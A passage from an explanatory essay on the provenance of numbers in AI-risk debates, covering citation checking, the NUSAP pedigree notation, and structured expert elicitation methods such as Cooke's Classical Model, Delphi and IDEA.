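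That figure is probably too low, because the audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier. HealthDay reports that the audit excluded the other 23 percent. Many of those must be books and websites, but fabricated references may be especially common among them, since a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own.

News coverage dropped a qualifier even from this audit. Headlines reported a twelvefold increase, which CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* dates from 2023 through 2025. The share of papers affected rose only about sixfold over that period, and tenfold by early 2026. The twelvefold increase seems to describe the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 to 51. The two measures differ because some papers contain several fabricated references.

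Checking that a source exists is much easier than checking that it supports a claim. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, uses a language model to check for support and publishes the results. On the site's page *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, the model checked a footnote to a sentence saying that a briefing paper highlighted over 10,000 reported AI safety incidents, 1.8 billion monthly visits to ChatGPT and a forecast of $200 billion in AI investment by 2025. The model found none of these figures in the cited source and marked the footnote "unverifiable".

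A reader who follows the footnote won't find the figures, but they may still be correct, since they could be in the briefing paper itself or on another page. Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, did the check in a single pass, and the record includes no error rate for it.

It's hard to know how seriously to take a flag without knowing the checker's error rates. Suppose 50 of a site's 1,000 footnotes are unsupported, and a checker catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the sound ones. It will correctly flag 45 footnotes and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of its warnings will be mistaken. If 300 footnotes were unsupported, about nine in ten of its warnings would be correct. To find the real rates, someone would have to check a random sample by hand, including footnotes that the checker had passed.

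### The methods applied to two AI figures

The claim that a brain holds 2.5 petabytes spread without a published derivation. The claim that a chatbot query uses ten times the energy of a web search began as a remark about money. The table shows how each method would have handled these claims.

| Method | 2.5 petabytes | Ten times a web search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration chain | Flags it, because nobody measured anything | Flags it, because neither side has a documented measurement | Very high, and requires access to the machines |
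| BioNumbers-style entry | Flags it, because there is no method to enter | Flags it if the entry quotes the original remark | Perhaps an hour for each figure |
| IPCC rules on sources | Flag it, because the source is a magazine column | Flag the news report, but probably pass the journal commentary | Many hours for authors, reviewers and editors |
| Check that the source exists | Misses it | Misses it | Almost nothing |
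| Check that the source supports the claim | Misses it | Might catch it at one step | Little, plus time to deal with false alarms |

Metrology has the strictest standard, and both figures would have failed it, along with nearly every other number in the debate. Outsiders couldn't measure ChatGPT's energy use in 2023, so insisting on a calibration chain would have left them with no estimate. But one of metrology's smaller requirements, dating each figure, would have been useful and easy to meet. If everyone who repeated the comparison had included the dates, readers would have seen that the chatbot figure was from 2023 and the web search figure from 2009.

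A database entry would probably have helped most for the effort. For the brain figure, a curator could have entered Reber's name and the magazine's, but would have found no method to enter. A method would also have been missing for Wickman's claim about what "most computational neuroscientists" think. For the chatbot, an entry quoting the source would have shown the word "cost" to anyone who looked up the energy figure. An entry for the 2.9 watt-hours could also have kept the words "at most" and the assumption of 2,000-token answers. However, someone would have to maintain the database, and people can copy a number without reading the note, as happened with the entry for 360 trillion synapses.

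The IPCC's rules would have kept both magazine articles about brain memory out of any key finding. AI Impacts would then have had to rely on its own calculation of 180 to 320 terabytes, which readers can at least check. The rules work less well for energy figures, because they depend partly on where a source appeared. They would exclude the Reuters article as support for a key finding, but its claim would look much more acceptable in the scientific journal where de Vries repeated it. They would also exclude Google's blog post, the only first-hand source for the energy a search uses.

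Automated checks would have found very little wrong with either chain. All the main sources exist, and most of them contain what later writers attributed to them. Reber's column does give 2.5 petabytes, and de Vries does give the 2.9 watt-hours that EPRI cited. A checker that looks at one citation at a time will approve every accurate citation, even if the original figure was a guess. It might have flagged the point where de Vries turned a remark about cost into one about energy, or the newspaper article that credited the petabyte figure to a paper whose main text never mentions it. It would also have had a good chance of catching the glacier error, because the figure of 500,000 square kilometres does not appear in the WWF report.

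A checker could do better by following each citation back to a measurement or calculation and flagging any chain that ends without one. That would catch the 2.5-petabyte figure. It would be less reliable for the 2.9-watt-hour figure, because that one does come from a calculation, and only someone who knows chatbots would question its assumption about answer length.

None of these methods requires redoing the arithmetic, though anyone who divided Reber's 2.5 petabytes by his own count of connections would have found the problem in less than a minute.

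## Recording the basis of expert judgements

Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction, so every estimate of it traces back to a person's judgement, which that person may have documented well, badly or not at all. Researchers in other fields have developed a notation that shows how good the basis for a number is, and procedures for asking experts for numbers.

### Five things to write down with a number

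The notation is called NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *The NUSAP Categories*, set it out in a book about uncertainty in science for policy. The Dutch environmental agency PBL includes it in its guidance, and PBL's *Goals and use* explains what each part is for:

- The numeral is the figure itself, which shouldn't look more exact than it is. "A million" is a valid numeral, and doesn't mean a number between 999,999 and 1,000,001.
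- The unit says what the figure counts, and can include extra information such as a date.
- The spread says how imprecise the figure is, as a plus-or-minus value, a percentage or a "factor of".
- The assessment is a judgement about reliability, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic".
- The pedigree grades how people produced the figure.

Experts grade the pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, which vary with the type of information. The table paraphrases one set of criteria for data on pollution emissions.

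| Score | Proxy (is it the quantity you want?) | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exactly | Controlled experiments, many direct measurements | Best practice in an established field | Against independent measurements of the same quantity |
| 3 | A good fit | Few direct measurements, historical data | Reliable and common, or the best in a young field | Against independent measurements of something closely related |
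| 2 | A different but well-correlated quantity | Indirect measurements, model results | Acceptable, with limited agreement on reliability | Against measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

Adding up the scores and dividing by the maximum, here 16, gives the figure's overall strength.

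### Merkle's and Stern's figures, scored

The next table applies the notation to Merkle's estimate of the brain's speed and to Stern's figure for the yearly chance of extinction, treating both as estimates of fact. Other people might reasonably choose different scores.

| | Merkle, 1989 | Stern, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 10¹⁶ | 0.1 |
| Unit | Synaptic operations per second in a human brain | Percent chance of human extinction per year, excluding climate change |
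| Spread | None given | None given |
| Assessment | Probably too high | A modelling assumption for discounting, too high as an estimate |
| Proxy | 2 | 3 |
| Empirical basis | 1 | 0 |
| Method | 1 | 0 |
| Validation | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 5/16, or 0.31 | 4/16, or 0.25 |

Merkle multiplied a synapse count by a firing rate, so any uncertainty range for his figure has to combine the uncertainty in both. If each could be off by a factor of ten, the product could be off by a factor of 100, but only if both errors were that large and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 26.

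The proxy score is 2 because people usually want to know how much computation it takes to do what a brain does, and a count of synaptic operations is a different quantity. *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (Merkle, 1989) quotes an exchange in which an early reader, Thomas Donaldson, raised this problem. Donaldson thought he might find reasons to doubt the estimate by a factor of ten, but called that "trivia" compared with the question of what the estimate meant.

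For the empirical basis, Merkle himself described the approach as counting the synapses and then having to "guess their speed of operation". He gets a point for validation because he compared the result with estimates based on the brain's energy use and on the retina.

Stern's figure scores well as a proxy because its definition is close to what a reader worried about extinction wants to know. It has no data or method behind it. It gets one point for validation because Stern's team compared it with how long humanity has already survived.

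The validation score reflects how good a comparison someone made, not whether the figure agreed with it. This is a problem for both figures here. Merkle's retina estimate was at least 100 times lower than 10¹⁶, and Stern's team remarked that 0.1 percent seemed high. A figure could score 4 even if excellent independent data had refuted it, so the disagreement has to go under "assessment".

The totals are also misleadingly close. Merkle had a textbook and a calculation, while Stern's figure gets three of its four points just for having a suitable definition. PBL recommends charts that show each criterion separately, with a green area for the lowest score any expert gave and an amber band for the disagreement between experts.

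A weak figure does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. PBL's guidance therefore plots each input's strength against its influence on a model's output. Stern's 0.1 percent was weak, but halving it would have barely changed his results. Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress, the source of most of the error in her forecast, was both weak and influential. A plot like this would have shown her that she should spend more time on that assumption.

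Costanza and Funtowicz (1992) also proposed rules for working out the grade of a calculation's result from the grades of its inputs. However, PBL's *Strengths and limitations* warns that NUSAP suits only simple calculations with few inputs, which would probably rule out grading Cotra's whole model this way.

### How to ask experts for a number

NUSAP describes a number that already exists. Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for producing one. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe several versions. A thorough one would go like this:

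1. Define the event, with a threshold and a deadline. It helps to test the wording first. AI Impacts asks trial respondents to talk aloud while they take its survey, so that it can hear what they think the questions mean.
2. Train the experts. With a few hours of practice, most people can learn to give ranges that reflect how much they know.
3. Collect a separate estimate from each expert, with reasons, before they hear each other's.
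4. Let the experts discuss their reasons.
5. Ask each of them for a revised estimate in private.
6. Combine the estimates.
7. Publish the question, the reasons and the spread of answers along with the result.

The first step can be surprisingly difficult. In an unpublished study, David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that this could happen. He pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then asked what properties such a disease would need, and most gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still called it impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

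Other people can check that reason, unlike a bare "impossible". But Manheim had argued against answers of zero, which may also have pushed up the estimates. The specialists did not want him to quote them because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.

Combining the estimates can also introduce errors. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, and the chance that it would then cause extinction. The first says 90 and 10 percent, the second 50 and 50, and the third 10 and 90. The median answer to each question is 50 percent, and multiplying the medians gives a 25 percent chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9, 25 and 9 percent, which have a median of 9 percent.

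Averaging ranges is also risky. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert who is 90 percent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another who is 90 percent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range, though both experts consider it unlikely to contain the quantity. Averaging the probabilities they give to each possible value is better because it keeps both ranges in the result.

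### Test questions or discussion

One way to combine experts' judgements is to give more weight to experts who do well on a test. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call Roger Cooke's method the best known of this type. The experts answer questions from their own field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. In a study of food-borne illness, for example, 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016.

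Each expert gives three numbers: a middle value, a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Cooke's method then calculates two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how often the truth falls where the expert said it would. Over 20 questions, about 18 of the true answers should lie between the low and high values. An expert could do well on this by giving very wide ranges, so the second score rewards narrow ones. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight.

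In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), experts defend their estimates to each other directly, then submit final ones anonymously, and the organisers combine them. The older Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, uses several rounds of anonymous summaries instead of open argument and tries to bring the experts to a consensus, which IDEA does not require.

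Discussion lets experts share information and correct mistakes, which no weighting formula can do. But Beard and colleagues warn that it can push a group towards its most extreme views, and that some people adjust their answers to avoid upsetting a consensus.

*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used Cooke's method from 2006 to 2015. Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They calculated each expert's weight from about 80 percent of a study's questions and scored the weighted combination on the rest. It beat an equally weighted combination in 42 of the 49 studies. If the weights made no difference, a result that good would happen about once in five million tries.

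To test whether some experts had just been lucky, they also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. The real panels had far larger differences between good and bad experts than chance would explain.

Cooke and colleagues also compared predictions of single values. The simplest method, averaging the experts' middle values, produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the best weighted method. They call this a "65% reduction in prediction error", but the reduction is smaller:

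1 − 1/1.65 ≈ 39 percent

Most of this gain comes from combining the experts' full ranges. Doing so with equal weights reduces the error by about 32 percent compared with simple averaging, and adding the weights reduces the remaining error by about 12 percent. In the question about ground beef, for example, the true answer was 200 and the average of the 48 middle values was 533. Combining the full ranges and then taking the middle gave an answer close to 200, with or without weights.

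Cooke helped write both of these evaluations of his own method, though the data are public. The studies also score the experts on test questions rather than the questions the organisers wanted answered. The improvement applies to quantities such as the number of contaminated samples. It may carry over to estimates of the year a given AI system arrives, but an estimated probability of extinction has no true percentage to be compared with, because extinction either happens or doesn't.

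Beard and colleagues give no comparable accuracy figures for Delphi and IDEA. The closest evidence comes from the Good Judgement Project, which had more than 2,000 people forecast world events. Training, working in teams and tracking results all helped, and a single hour of training noticeably improved accuracy. The best participants, known as superforecasters, did better than specialists and professional intelligence analysts, but they were significantly less successful when forecasting more than 12 months ahead.

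### How researchers collect estimates for AI

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that estimate the likelihood of existential risks. Forty-five percent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. The reviewers also informally rated each estimation method on four criteria, and the table gives their ratings for the methods that use opinions.

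| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of many opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions, as in Cooke's method | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Training and discussion, as in Delphi or IDEA | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Despite its record, Cooke's method works poorly for unprecedented catastrophes because nobody can write suitable test questions about them. For AI, Beard and colleagues recommend discussion-based methods instead of further simple surveys. Seth Baum, a critic, pointed out that more rigorous methods are harder to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this in *Existential Risk Assessment* but argued that the field could easily improve on both rigour and ease of use.

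The review also found that several publications cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate of existential risk. The paper was never published, and Beard and colleagues found no version online.

They list Stern's 0.1 percent as an opinion about extinction given without clear reasoning, though they mention that its purpose was to set a discount rate. Two years earlier, Rowe and Beard had themselves warned about reusing numbers chosen for such purposes.

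In 2020 Michael Aird began to collect such estimates in Convergence Analysis' *Database of existential risk estimates*. He noted there that people often cited one informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford. The survey had only 13 participants, according to Beard and colleagues' appendix, yet Aird believed it had influenced his own choice of career. He thought people relied on it because they knew of so few alternatives, and he expected people to use Toby Ord's estimates in the same way for years.

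Aird hoped that seeing many different estimates would stop readers from fixing on one. He also put a link to a blank copy of the spreadsheet first, so that readers could write down their own numbers before seeing anyone else's. This is a simple way to get the separate estimates that elicitation requires.

The database makes estimates easier to find but doesn't make them comparable. Aird warns on its front page that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures, that it is often hard to tell exactly what they were estimating, and that most entries have little context. The front page gives May 1, 2023 as the date of the last update.

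The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions. It runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and also surveys the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians.

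| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

The institute also analysed the forecasters' written reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity, and some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Readers can therefore see which future evidence would favour one side, such as how governments respond to a serious accident.

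Without precise definitions, forecasters can argue indefinitely about who was right. The median forecaster saw a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that foreign nationals lose access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count, because the question covered only initial releases and the models were already out.

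### Can a procedure improve a guess?

One objection is that documenting a guess makes it look like science, and there is some evidence for this. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Similarly, PBL concedes that NUSAP scores are partly subjective and that the choice of scorers can bias them. A strength of "0.31" may also look more precise than the judgements that produced it.

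A reader can compare the two flu estimates step by step, which makes them easier to criticise than two bare percentages would be. Estimates in words are even harder to compare than bare percentages. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of researchers considered extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, while Ord put the chance at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

Another objection is that nobody can check whether people are good at forecasting extinction or events a century away. Cooke's method needs test questions, and superforecasters have shown their skill mainly over periods of less than a year. Organisers could identify careless or overconfident forecasters by testing them on nearer events. The institute's panel, for example, predicted how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime in 2026, and the FBI's figures will show who was close. But the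 objection doesn't have a good answer yet, and Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how far success with short-term trends carries over to long-term ones.

AI Impacts replies that people cannot avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. The group argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. If Stern's formula had left out the chance of extinction, for example, it would have implicitly assumed that the chance was zero.

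This is a good reason to state and examine guesses, but a weak reason to trust the result. AI Impacts says its survey answers often warrant urgent further analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

### Errors before and after publication

Several errors in published risk probabilities happened while someone was producing the number, and a careful procedure could have prevented them. Defining the event would have separated extinction from permanent disempowerment, two outcomes that AI Impacts combined in its survey. Collecting estimates in private would have stopped Jan Leike from hearing an interviewer's range before giving his own. Recording the first and revised estimates separately would have kept Hinton's personal figure apart from the lower one he reached by considering others' views.

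Other errors happened later, when people misquoted figures whose qualifiers were available to them. Better documentation at the source might not have prevented these errors. AI Impacts published the exact wording of its questions, but Max Tegmark left out loss of control and disempowerment when he quoted the results. Stern's team explained what their 0.1 percent was for, but people still misquoted it.

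Beard and colleagues think researchers also have a motive to leave out qualifiers, because an author who admits uncertainty may seem less credible. They add that people often seem more willing to accept one famous person's judgement than a collective one. This gives a percentage from Hinton an advantage over one from a panel, however carefully the panel worked.

NUSAP might help a little because it puts the qualifiers next to the number. "0.1 percent a year, assumed for discounting" is short enough to quote in full, so anyone who drops the qualifier has to do so deliberately, whereas a long explanation in an annex is much easier to leave out by accident.

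The Forecasting Research Institute's result will be a good test of whether people quote expert estimates in full. Its median expert saw a 10 percent chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid. Someone who leaves out the condition and the death toll could report that experts see "a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe". That would seem to confirm Hinton's figure and the 2022 survey, although the three estimates are for different events.
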